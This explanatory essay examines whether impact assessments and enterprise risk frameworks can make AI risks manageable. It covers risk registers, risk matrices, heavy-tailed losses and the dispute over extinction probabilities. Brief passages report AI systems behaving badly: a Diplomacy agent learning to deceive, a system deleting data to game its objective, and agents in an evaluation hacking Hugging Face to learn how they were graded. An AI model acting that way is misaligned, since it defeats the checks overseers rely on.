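# Whether impact assessments and enterprise risk frameworks can make AI risks manageable

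## What impact assessments and enterprise risk frameworks are

An impact assessment is a structured study of whom a system may harm, how, and what its owner will do about it. Organisations usually carry one out before they start using the system. Enterprise risk management is an ongoing process for finding, ranking, treating and monitoring all the risks to an organisation's objectives, including fires, lawsuits, hackers and poor sales. Both practices are older than modern AI. Governments and companies now apply them to AI systems, and much of AI governance consists of one or the other.

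The argument for relying on impact assessments and enterprise risk frameworks is that if an organisation works through a broad, structured list of possible harms, it and its regulators can find the important ones and keep them acceptable. The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks in the United States, acted on that claim in November 2026, when it gave its examiners a framework for judging how banks use AI in lending, payments and fraud detection. The framework includes an illustrative scheme for sorting those uses into risk tiers. Some legislatures have made assessments a legal duty, and the companies that build the most capable models publish their own safety frameworks.

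Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Frameworks and Standards* that risk management standards have been used for decades in high-stakes fields such as medical devices and aviation. Most of the standards' track record therefore comes from technologies other than AI. The researchers also find that the standards are often abstract, slow to update, and not designed with the most capable general-purpose models in mind.

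### The risk management cycle

The usual sequence of steps comes from ISO's *Risk management* (2018), better known by its number, ISO 31000. ISO is the International Organization for Standardization, a federation of national standards bodies, and it meant these guidelines to fit any organisation and any type of risk. Take a delivery company that worries about road accidents. It would go through the cycle like this:

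1. Set the scope and the criteria. The company decides which vans, drivers and roads it is considering, and how many injuries per million kilometres it would put up with.
2. Identify the risks. It lists what could go wrong and why: worn brakes, tired drivers, ice.
3. Analyse them. For each item it estimates how likely an accident is and how bad it would be.
4. Evaluate them. It compares the estimates with the criteria from the first step and decides which risks need action.
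5. Treat them. It replaces brakes and shortens shifts.
6. Monitor and review. It watches the accident count, and if the count is worse than expected it goes round again.

Consultation with the people affected and record-keeping run alongside all six.

The criteria come first because a company that sees the risk estimates before deciding what is acceptable can set the limit just above them. The last step matters because treatment can fail. ISO calls a measure that changes a risk a "control" and notes that controls do not always have the intended or assumed effect. The risk that remains after treatment is called residual risk, and the company has to decide whether that is acceptable too.

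ISO 31000 is guidance and contains no requirements, as *Risk management guidelines* from BSI, the British standards body, makes clear. A company therefore cannot fail to comply with it. The 2018 edition is current, and a third edition is at the committee draft stage at ISO.

### Two definitions of risk

ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". An effect is any deviation from what the organisation expected, and it can be good or bad. A surprise surge in orders therefore counts as a risk, just as a crash does.

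People who write product safety standards use a different definition. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly published *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, which defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. The probability depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, how often the hazardous event happens, and how far anyone can avoid or limit the harm. For the delivery company, these might be the number of cyclists on its routes, the rate of brake failure, and the room a cyclist has to swerve.

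Suppose a company's van hits a cyclist. The injury itself counts under the safety definition of risk, but under the ISO 31000 definition it counts only to the extent that it affects the company's objectives, for example through a lawsuit or a lost contract. Buying liability insurance lowers the company's financial risk without changing the cyclist's risk of injury. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) exclude transferring or accepting a risk from their account of mitigation because neither reduces harm.

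The two definitions can be reconciled, because a company can adopt "injure nobody" as an objective and ISO counts anyone a decision can affect as a stakeholder. But the cyclist has no say in whether the company adopts that objective. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues compromise by taking the order of the steps from ISO 31000 and the content from Guide 51, since they think protecting people is the main aim when dealing with frontier AI.

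Guide 51 also has limits. It defines harm as injury or damage to health, or damage to property or the environment. A person who loses a job interview because of a biased ranking has suffered none of these, so anyone who wants to apply the guide's definition of safety to hiring software has to widen "harm" first. The guide defines "safe" as protected from recognised hazards that are likely to cause harm. A product can meet that standard and still carry a hazard that nobody has recognised, or one that was judged unlikely to cause harm. Safety in this sense means reducing risk to a tolerable level, and ISO/IEC tie "tolerable" to the current values of society, which leaves open who decides what those values are.

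### One system, or the whole organisation

Impact assessment and enterprise risk management both draw on this cycle, but they differ in whose losses they concern and how much they cover. People often talk about them as if they were the same thing.

An impact assessment is about people outside the organisation, or at least people affected by its decisions, and it usually covers one system. Canadian federal departments, for example, fill in a standard form for an automated decision system. Enterprise risk management is about the organisation itself. Quinn, Chua and colleagues (2025) describe its main purpose, in both public bodies and private firms, as safeguarding the enterprise's mission, finances and reputation. They wrote their guide, *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards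 agency.

The mechanics are simple enough. Each part of the organisation keeps a risk register, which is a table with one line per risk. Every line has an estimate of likelihood and an estimate of impact, and their product is the exposure:

exposure = likelihood × impact

Managers higher up merge the registers, put the entries on a common scale and rank them. The board receives a risk profile, which ranks the most significant risks and deliberately leaves out the rest. The board then tells managers its risk appetite, the amount and type of risk it will take on, and they turn this into narrower tolerances. In an example from Quinn and colleagues, the appetite is that email should work for the large majority of the day, and the tolerance is that it must not go down for more than five minutes during core hours.

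NIST wants AI to go through the same process. Witte (2026), in *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, a draft that NIST opened for comment in October, proposes that registers of technology risks feed into the enterprise profile. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) includes AI among those technologies, under the federal government's new name for it, "super intelligence". It says the purpose is to let executives compare technical risks with other risks by putting all of them in financial, mission and reputational terms.

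Putting a dollar figure on a problem helps because boards pay attention to money and can then weigh the problem on equal terms with other budget requests, such as building repairs. The drawback is that harm to outsiders enters the comparison only after somebody has converted it into harm to the organisation.

### The main documents for AI

Three documents apply these ideas to AI specifically.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary guidance for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI. It divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers policies, roles and accountability, and applies throughout. "Map" means identifying a particular system's context and what could go wrong, "measure" means assessing and tracking those risks, and "manage" means ranking them and acting on them. Version 1.0 is still current, although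 NIST is revising it. According to the project's home page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, NIST added a companion profile for generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note on critical infrastructure in April 2026. A change of government can also change which harms the framework lists. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove its references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

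ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO/IEC, 2023) is a standard for AI management systems, the policies and processes an organisation uses to direct its work on AI. Unlike ISO 31000, it contains requirements, and an organisation can seek certification against them. IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* explains that a candidate must work out, among other things, the internal and external issues that bear on its AI, what interested parties need, and whether it is acting as provider, producer, user or partner. The 2023 text is current, and a European edition, ISO/IEC (2026), came out in March 2026. A certificate shows that the organisation has a process, but is weaker evidence about how much harm any one of its systems does.

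ISO/IEC 42005, now in its first edition, is the companion guide to impact assessment (ISO/IEC, 2025). It covers how and when to assess an AI system's effects on individuals and societies, what to write down, and how to connect the result to the organisation's risk management.

### One hiring tool in two documents

Imagine a retailer that buys software to rank job applications. The company and all the figures are invented. A page of its impact assessment might look like this:

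> The tool ranks applications for shop and warehouse jobs. We receive about 40,000 a year, and recruiters read the top 12,000. Applicants with a gap of more than a year in their work history may lose out. There are about 8,000 of them a year, and many were ill or were caring for someone. When we ran last year's applications through the tool, it put 20% of the applicants with a gap into the top group, and 32.5% of the others. At equal rates, 2,400 people with a gap would have reached a recruiter. Under the tool 1,600 did, which is 800 fewer. We will remove employment dates from the data and repeat the test every quarter. In a trial, removing the dates cut the shortfall from 800 people to 240. That leaves about 240 people a year whom the tool ranks low for reasons we have not found.

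The same problem then goes into the company's risk register.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Risk | Discrimination claim over the application-ranking tool |
| Likelihood | 10% a year |
| Severity | $2 million |
| Exposure | $200,000 a year |
| Mitigation | Remove employment dates; test quarterly (cost: $50,000 a year) |
| Owner | Head of recruitment |
| Residual risk | 3% a year × $2 million = $60,000 a year |
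| Status | Open; next review in March |

The register adds a named person who has to answer for the problem, a budget and a date, all of which the assessment lacked. The mitigation costs $50,000 and lowers the company's exposure by $140,000, so the company has a selfish reason to pay for it, which favours the applicants up to a point.

Suppose recruiters could give most of the remaining 240 people a chance by reading every application with a career gap, at a cost of $120,000 a year. This would save the company at most the remaining $60,000. By the register's measure, it is sensible to stop there, so 240 people a year keep losing their chance even though nobody has made a mistake or acted in bad faith. If the law made a successful claim cost $6 million, the residual exposure would be $180,000 and the extra reading would start to look worth the money, though the harm to the applicants would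 be the same.

Ranking is also a problem, because a $200,000 exposure may look small beside a ransomware attack that the same company estimates at $3 million, and the company then leaves the smaller exposure out of the profile that the board sees.

### Catastrophic, diffuse and long-horizon harm

The hiring tool is an easy case because it is one system with one owner, and the company can measure the harm with last year's data. Three classes of harm are harder to handle.

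Catastrophic harm is harm on the scale of mass death, vast economic loss or lasting loss of human control. For example, a model could help a small group make and release a virus that kills millions of people.

Diffuse harm is spread thinly across many people and comes from many systems together, so no single system is clearly the cause. Suppose hundreds of employers buy tools that rank job applicants, and each tool scores applicants slightly lower for career gaps. If forty of these employers reject an applicant with a gap, that person may be out of work for a year, but each employer can truthfully report that its tool had a small effect.

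Long-horizon harm appears or builds up years after the decisions that led to it. If hospitals let software read most scans, trainee radiologists get less practice, and fifteen years later there may be too few doctors who can catch the software's errors.

A single development can belong to more than one of these classes, and the official definitions exclude none of them. NIST's framework explicitly allows for risks that are long-term, improbable or systemic. The difficulty is in carrying out the steps. The delivery company gets a new accident count every month, but there is no comparable data on engineered pandemics. Guide 51's procedure starts from a product's likely users, its intended use and its reasonably foreseeable misuse. That list is manageable for a chainsaw but open-ended for a model that will attempt almost any task in text. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues observe that most risk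 management standards for AI predate such models and address narrow systems, which do one job. They also find little stable scientific consensus to fill the gap.

### Four conditions

These methods make a given harm manageable only if four conditions all hold. An assessment that meets only two or three may still do some good, for instance by alerting a journalist or a regulator, but it does not support the claim that the organisation can keep the harm acceptable.

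1. Someone foresees the harm. The retailer tested for career gaps because a member of staff thought of them. Had nobody done so, the assessment would have come out clean.
2. Someone estimates its size well enough to rank it. High precision is unnecessary. It makes little difference whether the tool costs 800 people an interview or 700, but it matters a great deal whether the figure is 800 or 8. For rare events the error can be far larger than that, and because exposure is a product, a likelihood that is wrong by a factor of a thousand can move a risk from the bottom of the register to the top.
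3. Someone sets a limit, and the limit binds. The retailer's assessment has a number for the people still losing out and no figure at which the company must switch the tool off. A limit that managers can raise whenever a product is about to cross it would be hardly better than none.
4. Someone has both the power and the motive to act. The head of recruitment can presumably suspend the tool. If that person's bonus depends on filling posts quickly, the name in the "owner" row is worth less than it appears to be. For the applicant with forty rejections, it is hard to say whose name would go in that row at all.

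## Whether rare and unprecedented harms can be given probabilities

Before a company can rank a harm, someone has to estimate its size. The usual measure is expected loss, which is the probability of each possible outcome multiplied by its severity, summed over all outcomes. A warehouse with a 1% chance each year of a $5 million fire has an expected fire loss of $50,000 a year. The exposure figure in a risk register is the same calculation for a single outcome.

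An insurer that covers 10,000 such warehouses can rely on the number because it will see about 100 fires a year. In 19 years out of 20, the count will fall between 80 and 120, so premiums based on the average will roughly cover the claims. The economist Frank Knight reserved "risk" for cases like this. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *Redefining uncertainty in our unpredictable world* (2026) quotes his 1921 condition, that "the distribution of the outcome in a group of instances is known". Knight used "uncertainty" for situations so close to unique that there is no group to count.

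In *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2024) explains that people facing Knightian uncertainty may know that a course of action could produce bad outcomes A, B, C, D and E, but know almost nothing about the probability of each. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that frontier AI is a harder case because nobody can list all the possible bad outcomes. It proposes that people write detailed disaster scenarios and that underwriters then estimate the likelihood of each and the losses it would cause. This would add outcomes to the list, but there is no way to check how many are still missing.

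A single probability can conceal how little is known about an outcome. A common view in economics is that Knightian uncertainty does not exist, since anyone forced to bet on an outcome will reveal a probability. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) uses a die to show what is lost in such a bet. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI-caused apocalypse.) The bettor has seen three of the die's six sides, one with a star and two blank. A reasonable bettor would put the chance of rolling a star at 1/3, going by those three sides. But all the bettor knows is that at least one of the six sides has a star and that as many as four could. Lohn calls the lower figure, 1/6, the Belief in a star and the upper one, 4/6, its Plausibility. The gap between them comes from the bettor's ignorance of the three unseen sides.

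### Heavy-tailed losses

Even where there is a record to count, a few huge events may dominate the expected loss. Suppose an industry's yearly loss from accidents, in millions of dollars, follows this rule:

P(loss > x) = x^(−1.1), for x of at least 1

Half of all years cost less than $1.9 million. The mean is 1.1 / (1.1 − 1) = 11, so the expected loss is $11 million a year, almost six times the loss in a typical year, because of the tail. Under this rule, losses above $x million contribute a share x^(−0.1) of the mean. Losses above $1,024 million therefore contribute half of the mean, and one happens once in 2,048 years.

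A company with 50 years of records has a 98% chance of never having had such a year. About 70% of the mean comes from losses that happen less often than once in 50 years, so the mean calculated from the company's records will probably be far too low.

A statistician might fit the curve to the 50 ordinary losses and use it to estimate the tail. The estimated exponent would have a standard error of about 0.16. If the true exponent is 1.25, the mean is $5 million. If it is 1.05, the mean is $21 million, and at 1 or below the mean is infinite. The typical year looks much the same in all these cases. Real losses are limited by how much there is to lose, but the mean then depends on where the limit is set. Counting every loss above $1,024 million as exactly $1,024 million lowers the mean from $11 million to $6 million.

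Extrapolation sometimes works. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, give the example of asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and physics connects the energy of an impact to its frequency, so they can estimate how often a very large one will come. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, considers the same method for terrorism and AI, and notes that only terrorism has caused enough deaths to draw a trend line. A trend line for AI deaths would also describe current systems, while the worry is about future ones.

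### What a clean record can show

If an event has probability p each year, the chance of n years passing without it is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, the highest yearly probability consistent with n event-free years at the usual 95% confidence level. After ten event-free years, the yearly probability could still be about one in four. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 event-free years.

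The wait is shorter if operating years can be added up across many similar machines, and nuclear engineers do this with reactors. But the machines have to be alike and fail independently. A developer could run 30,000 copies of a model for one year, but the copies share the same flaws, so if one fails under some unusual condition, the rest probably will too. If that condition did not arise during the year, 30,000 copy-years without a failure provide little more evidence than one. The developer will also have replaced the model long before enough operating time accumulates.

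The same arithmetic applies to testing before release. Three thousand test requests without a dangerous answer show that the failure rate for similar requests is below 1 in 1,000. At a rate just under that limit, a service that handles a million requests a day would still fail nearly 1,000 times daily. The limit may also not hold for people who want a dangerous answer, because they do not choose their requests at random.

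None of this shows that the risk is high. It may be zero, and the clean record would look the same.

Engineers can do better than wait for accidents by testing a system's parts separately. Suppose an accident happens only if two safeguards fail together. If each safeguard passes 300 tests without a failure, that puts each failure rate below 1 in 100. Multiplying the two rates gives 1 in 10,000 after 600 tests, whereas testing the safeguards together would take 30,000 tests to reach the same figure. The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. If a stolen password disables both one time in 1,000, the true rate is at least ten times the calculated one, and testing each safeguard separately would not reveal this.

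### Risk matrices

Many organisations use a risk matrix instead of expected losses or failure rates. The matrix is a coloured grid with probability on one side and severity on the other, and they rank each risk by the cell it falls in. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) worked out how this affects the ranking. Standards had spread the matrices to fields as different as highway construction and counter-terrorism, but Cox found little rigorous research on whether they improve decisions.

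Take the simplest grid, with both scales running from 0 to 1 and a cut at 0.5 on each. A risk that is low on both scales rates "low", one that is high on both rates "high", and the other two cells rate "medium". Now compare two risks:

| Probability | Severity | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.45 | Low | 0.2025 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | Medium | 0.0475 |

The matrix puts the second risk above the first, although the first has more than four times the expected loss.

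The grid correctly ranks every "high" risk above every "low" one, because high risks have an expected loss of at least 0.25 and low risks have less. But if risks are scattered evenly over the grid, only one pair in eight has one risk in each of those two corners, and the matrix cannot reliably order the other pairs. Cox says that in some cases a typical matrix can compare fewer than 10% of pairs correctly and unambiguously.

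Cox's harshest finding is that a matrix can be "worse than useless" for risks whose probability falls as their severity rises. If probability and severity always add up to 0.75, for example, a risk with probability 0.2 and severity 0.55 rates "medium" and has an expected loss of 0.11, while one with probability 0.35 and severity 0.4 rates "low" and has an expected loss of 0.14. Every "low" risk in this example has an expected loss at least as large as every "medium" one, so a manager would do better choosing between them at random than following the ratings. The blog Eight to Late (2009) points out that such patterns are common, because many situations mix frequent small losses with rare large ones. An organisation that rates biased rankings and engineered pandemics on the same matrix has this mix.

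Talbot (2018), a practitioner who defends risk matrices, accepts that they can mislead when inexperienced or biased people use them. Talbot values them because they help a workshop reach a timely result and present complicated data at a glance. Those are fair reasons to start a discussion with a matrix, but they don't justify using its colours to set spending priorities, and Cox's results count against doing so. A firm that has real numbers for likelihood and severity can multiply them. It has no such numbers for the rare harms, so managers use words like "unlikely" and "severe", which different people apply differently. Cox notes that two users can give opposite ratings to the same quantitative risk.

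### Why AI harms are hard to predict, and how to prepare

In all these examples, someone had already named the event. In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) is more concerned with events that nobody has named. Kolt borrows the term "black swan" from Nassim Taleb, who uses it for an extreme event that is hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards.

Kolt gives several reasons to expect such events from AI. Abilities can appear suddenly as developers train larger models for longer, and people see only the abilities they test for. An AI agent trained to play the board game Diplomacy unexpectedly learned to deceive its opponents. Researchers adapted models built for drug discovery, and in six hours the models designed 40,000 chemical warfare agents. Harm may also arise from interactions among many systems, firms and institutions, and testing one model would not reveal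 it. People also tend to dismiss risks that look improbable or are hard to quantify, and Kolt says conventional risk analysis encourages this.

Kolt also raises a problem of timing, taken from David Collingridge. A new technology is easy to change, but its effects are unknown. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is embedded in the economy, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Kolt proposes five principles for regulators:

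1. **Anticipation.** Regulators should make large-scale harm an explicit concern and collect current information about what models can do, through their own tests, compulsory disclosure and protection for whistleblowers.
2. **Diversification.** They should use several measures whose failures are uncorrelated, aimed at different points such as chip suppliers, developers and users, and ideally run by more than one regulator.
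3. **Scalability.** Oversight has to keep working as systems multiply. A rule that a person must check every decision may fail here, so Kolt wants investment in automated auditing.
4. **Experimentation.** Regulators should try out new methods and measure the results.
5. **Recalibrating risk.** Cost-benefit analysis should give greater weight to the worst outcomes.

Most of this does not require a probability of catastrophe. Diversification guards against the stolen-password problem, in which one cause defeats every safeguard. Kolt's example of an experiment is a bounty scheme that pays people to find flaws in AI systems. The regulator tests the scheme by planting flaws and seeing whether anyone reports them. This helps with the shortage of data, because the regulator can plant as many flaws as it likes. If the bounty hunters find 300 out of 300, the miss rate for flaws of that kind is probably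 below 1 in 100. They may still miss kinds of flaws that the regulator did not think to plant.

The fifth principle is harder to apply because Kolt does not say how much greater the weight should be. Doubling the weight would support very different laws from multiplying it by a thousand.

### The dispute over extinction estimates

Extinction is the extreme case, and the one where people have argued most about whether governments should use probabilities at all. Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, say governments should not. They consider how a forecaster could justify a number to a sceptic.

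Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters cannot estimate the risk of extinction from AI by counting similar past cases, as a car insurer does, because there are none. People have proposed the extinction of animals and the industrial revolution as comparisons, but neither helps predict whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Forecasters also have no reliable model of technological progress and politics, as astronomers have for asteroids. They have to rely on personal judgement, and judgements differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events, spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at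 0.38%.

Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't simply trust the forecaster with the best record. In their thought experiment, one forecaster reports the true probability of every event, while another also knows it but never reports less than 1%. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a standard way of scoring forecasts, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show with 95% confidence that the first is better. They conclude that nobody could ever detect a forecaster who overestimates rare events.

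This claim is too strong because it assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in which questions each one gets outweighs the difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels and something like 100,000 forecasts are enough. If all the questions concern events with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 are enough. But nobody has 1,000 settled questions about catastrophes comparable to losing control of AI. The conclusion about extinction forecasts therefore still holds, but it rests on the lack of comparable cases, and the scoring argument adds little.

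They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, the penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then happens is unlimited, which gives forecasters a reason to err on the high side. They say there are also reasons to expect underestimates, but leave those out because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want restrictions.

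Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should adopt policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and should reject restrictions on AI development. A reader replied under their essay that if nobody knows the risk, nobody knows that restrictions are unnecessary, and that a policy should also help if the risk is high. Showing that a 10% estimate is unreliable removes one reason for restricting AI, but it gives no reason to think that 10% is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore need a further premise to reject restrictions, and they argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

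In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Tokson argues that this premise would invalidate much of existing law, since regulators have long acted on climate change and pandemics without exact numbers. The objection seems right about the premise as stated. A weaker version, that costlier restrictions need better evidence, would survive the objection, but it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough.

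#### Building an estimate from its parts

Tokson also argues that the probability of extinction can be estimated. In most scenarios, somebody builds an AI more capable than people, the AI fails to share human goals, and it displaces us. Tokson says each of these steps has precedents. Machines already beat people at chess and Go. One AI system trained to sort data quickly deleted the data instead because that was quickest. Since humans came to dominate the planet, other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the earlier rate. On this approach, multiplying the estimated probabilities of the steps gives the probability of extinction.

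This answers part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection. Animal extinctions are not evidence about whether anyone will build such a machine, but Tokson uses them only for the last step, where they have some relevance. Even there, the multiplication requires the fraction of species that die out when living alongside a more capable one, and an extinction rate 1,000 times higher than before does not give that fraction. Each later part also has to be a conditional probability, such as the probability that an AI fails to share human goals given that it is more capable than people. A program that deletes its data is weak evidence about that probability.

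Suppose we do not know whether each of three steps has a 1% or a 90% chance, and consider both equally likely. The average for each step is 45.5%, and multiplying the three averages gives a risk of 9.4%. But in seven of the eight possible combinations, the risk is below 1%. Almost all of the 9.4% comes from the one combination in which every step is likely. Bates makes this point about estimates of catastrophe from out-of-control AI in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, and calls means "misleading" when the inputs range over orders of magnitude. Bates's best estimate is about 1.6%. Someone calculating an expected loss still needs the mean, because the one bad combination might be the real one. The breakdown also shows that finding out which combination we are in would be worth a lot of money. Broader attempts to calculate AI risk face the same difficulty on a larger scale.

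A single probability can also obscure why experts disagree. Lohn discusses a study in which a "concerned" group put the chance of existential catastrophe at 25% and a "sceptical" group put it at 0.1%, a 250-fold difference. Lohn splits an opinion into certainty that catastrophe will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance, which together add up to one. The sceptics might assign these values of 0.0005, 0.4995 and 0.5, and the concerned group 0.0005, 0.0015 and 0.998. Dividing the first value by the sum of the first two gives the original 0.1% and 25%. In this example, the groups have equally weak evidence for catastrophe and differ only over the evidence against it.

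Nobody asked them, so this is only a possibility. Lohn admits that people would still be quantifying the unknowable, and that different rules for combining experts' judgments can give odd results. If one expert puts 15% of their belief on catastrophe, another puts 20%, and both put the rest on no catastrophe, one rule gives a combined Plausibility of 4% and another gives 32%. A risk register needs a single number to rank each risk, and this method will often fail to provide one. But a minister who saw its results would know to ask next how strong the evidence is on each side.

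### Maximin

Tokson has a second argument, for use when no estimate is available. Under the maximin rule, a government picks the policy whose worst outcome is the least bad. Here is an invented example, with outcomes in arbitrary units:

| Policy | If AI is fairly safe | If AI is very dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | +100 | −10,000 |
| Restrict | +20 | −50 |

The worst outcome of restricting is −50 and the worst outcome of allowing is −10,000, so restricting is the maximin choice, and identifying it doesn't require estimating the chance that AI is dangerous.

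The standard objection to maximin is that it ignores probability even when probability ought to matter. It would restrict AI even if the chance of danger were one in a billion, or if the benefit of allowing AI were +1,000 instead of +100. Followed consistently, it would also forbid most new medicines. An ordinary expected-value calculation would favor restriction only if the chance of danger were above about 0.8%. The tournament medians of 0.38% and 3% fall on either side of that threshold, so under expected value the choice of estimate changes the decision.

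Defenders of maximin answer that they use it only in special cases. Kolt reports that Sunstein considers it a poor general guide to policy but a useful one under Knightian uncertainty. Tokson applies it where a technology creates a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe. But calling a risk nontrivial is a judgement about probability, so anyone who can make that judgement knows something about how likely the harm is. Tokson relies on a survey in which a majority of AI experts gave extinction or its equivalent at least a 10% chance. The AI experts in the tournament gave generally lower estimates, with three-quarters saying 12% or less and half saying 3% or less.

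Maximin also gives no guidance when two policies have equally bad worst outcomes. Suppose a country that restricts AI meets a pandemic without the drugs AI would have found, and loses as much as it feared losing from AI. Both policies then have a worst outcome of −10,000. Kolt recognizes this difficulty and says that neither action nor inaction is safe by default. Some pandemic lockdowns did harm by cutting access to healthcare, while government intervention sped up vaccines.

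A narrower case for precaution remains. A measure is worth having across a wide range of probabilities if it costs little, prevents much of the harm in the worst case and adds no comparable danger of its own. Tokson's example, California's proposed safety requirements for frontier developers, arguably met these conditions. This case does not extend to a ban on new models, because the costs and side effects of a ban are large and unknown.

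### Learning from harm

The economist Bronwyn Howell agrees that nobody can list or measure the harms in advance, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, written for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), Howell (2024) argues that risk management cannot prevent harm from outcomes that nobody can know beforehand, so some harm is inevitable while society learns. Howell wants rules for particular uses, arrangements to redress harm after it occurs, and insurance. Howell also proposes a compensation fund, possibly an international one, in a passage quoted in HealthExec's *4 points crucial to the nimble regulation of GenAI*.

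Howell took the argument further in AEI's *Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (2025), using the example of Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865. The act required a person with a red flag to walk at least 60 yards ahead of any self-propelled vehicle. Drivers lost the benefit of speed, and the public never learned how fast the machines could go. When Parliament repealed the rule in 1896, Howell says, people failed to get out of the way and many more were harmed. The article gives no casualty figures, so the size of the effect is unclear.

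Howell has a point about ordinary harms. The retailer found the bias in its ranking tool by running real applications through it, and could not have worked out the figure of 800 people beforehand. People can learn this way when each mistake is small, someone can trace its cause, and there is time to correct it before the next one. Car accidents mostly meet these conditions, but the release of a virus does not. In the heavy-tailed example, a society that waited for experience could easily go centuries without a loss above $1 billion, even though losses of that size make up half of the expected total.

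AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) describes a practice that offers a middle way. Drug companies test a new drug in laboratories and then on people under supervision before regulators approve it, and they keep watching for side effects once it is on sale. This lets them learn from experience, including bad experience, while few people are exposed. Howell doubts that such regimes suit general-purpose models, but the example still shows that a government can be cautious and learn at the same time.

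Under the insurance proposal, insurers would need a probability to set premiums, but Howell starts from the position that there isn't one. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that insurers have been excluding AI from their policies. It cites a 2025 analysis in which generative AI failed three of the industry's nine tests of insurability and was under strain on five more. EconoFact attributes the exclusions to a lack of reliable data on AI incidents and insurers' fear that losses could be exceedingly high. A compensation fund avoids the need for an exact premium, but somebody still has to decide how much to put in it, and a large enough catastrophe might leave nobody to compensate.

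### Policies that do not wait for a number

Narayanan and Kapoor have since said more about what to do instead of calculating probabilities. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that even the direction of a policy's effects may be unknown, and that governments should prefer policies that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. They call this aim resilience, which means acting beforehand so that society can limit the damage when something goes wrong. Many of the measures they list, including early warning systems, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government, would help whichever view of AI is right.

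"AI as Normal Technology" acknowledges that one group of measures, such as promoting competition through openly released models, would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligent system harder to control. The paper recommends pursuing such measures cautiously for now. Anyone who does so, even without stating a probability, is acting as if the chance of the bad case is low enough to justify them. If open release would do a thousand times more harm in the bad case than good in the normal one, it is worth doing only if the chance of the bad case is below about 1 in 1,000.

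In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that takes superintelligence seriously, disputes much of this view, including the idea that policymakers can set "speculative" risks aside.

By May 2026 the two had moved a little towards the weaker principle. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* accepts that precaution is sometimes warranted, but asks for stronger justification the more a measure restricts people who did no harm or bypasses normal lawmaking. It treats testing before release as a fairly mild intervention that could give defenders time to prepare. Their case against tighter control now rests largely on the practical argument that open models trail the best closed ones by only months, so restrictions gain little time. They also concede that governments have done little to build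 the resilience they recommend, which weakens the case for relying on resilience, at least in the near term.

In 2024, Tokson had to illustrate misaligned AI with a chatbot that insulted its users. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe how hundreds of OpenAI agents got access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. There is now better evidence for estimating the probability of misaligned behaviour, but an estimate also requires the number of runs in which nothing happened, and none of these incidents shows how often such behaviour would end in catastrophe.

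Several of the writers want governments to collect that material deliberately. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) warns that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for better evidence to delay regulation, and sets out 15 regulatory goals for finding and studying AI risks. Narayanan and Kapoor also support "evidence-seeking" policies. The research group LawAI argues for starting early because the capacity to govern very powerful AI takes years to build, and a government that waits for the danger to become clear will not have the staff or institutions to respond.

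## Whose losses count and who does the assessing

Even if everyone agreed on the probability of every harm, a company could follow good risk management practice and still leave other people in great danger. Its risk register covers the company's own losses, while most of the harm may fall on outsiders.

### Losses that the company does not bear

Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a product with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected loss to society is $10 billion a year. The company cannot lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is at most $10 million a year ($10 billion / 1,000). At least 99.9% of the expected loss is therefore an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the decision.

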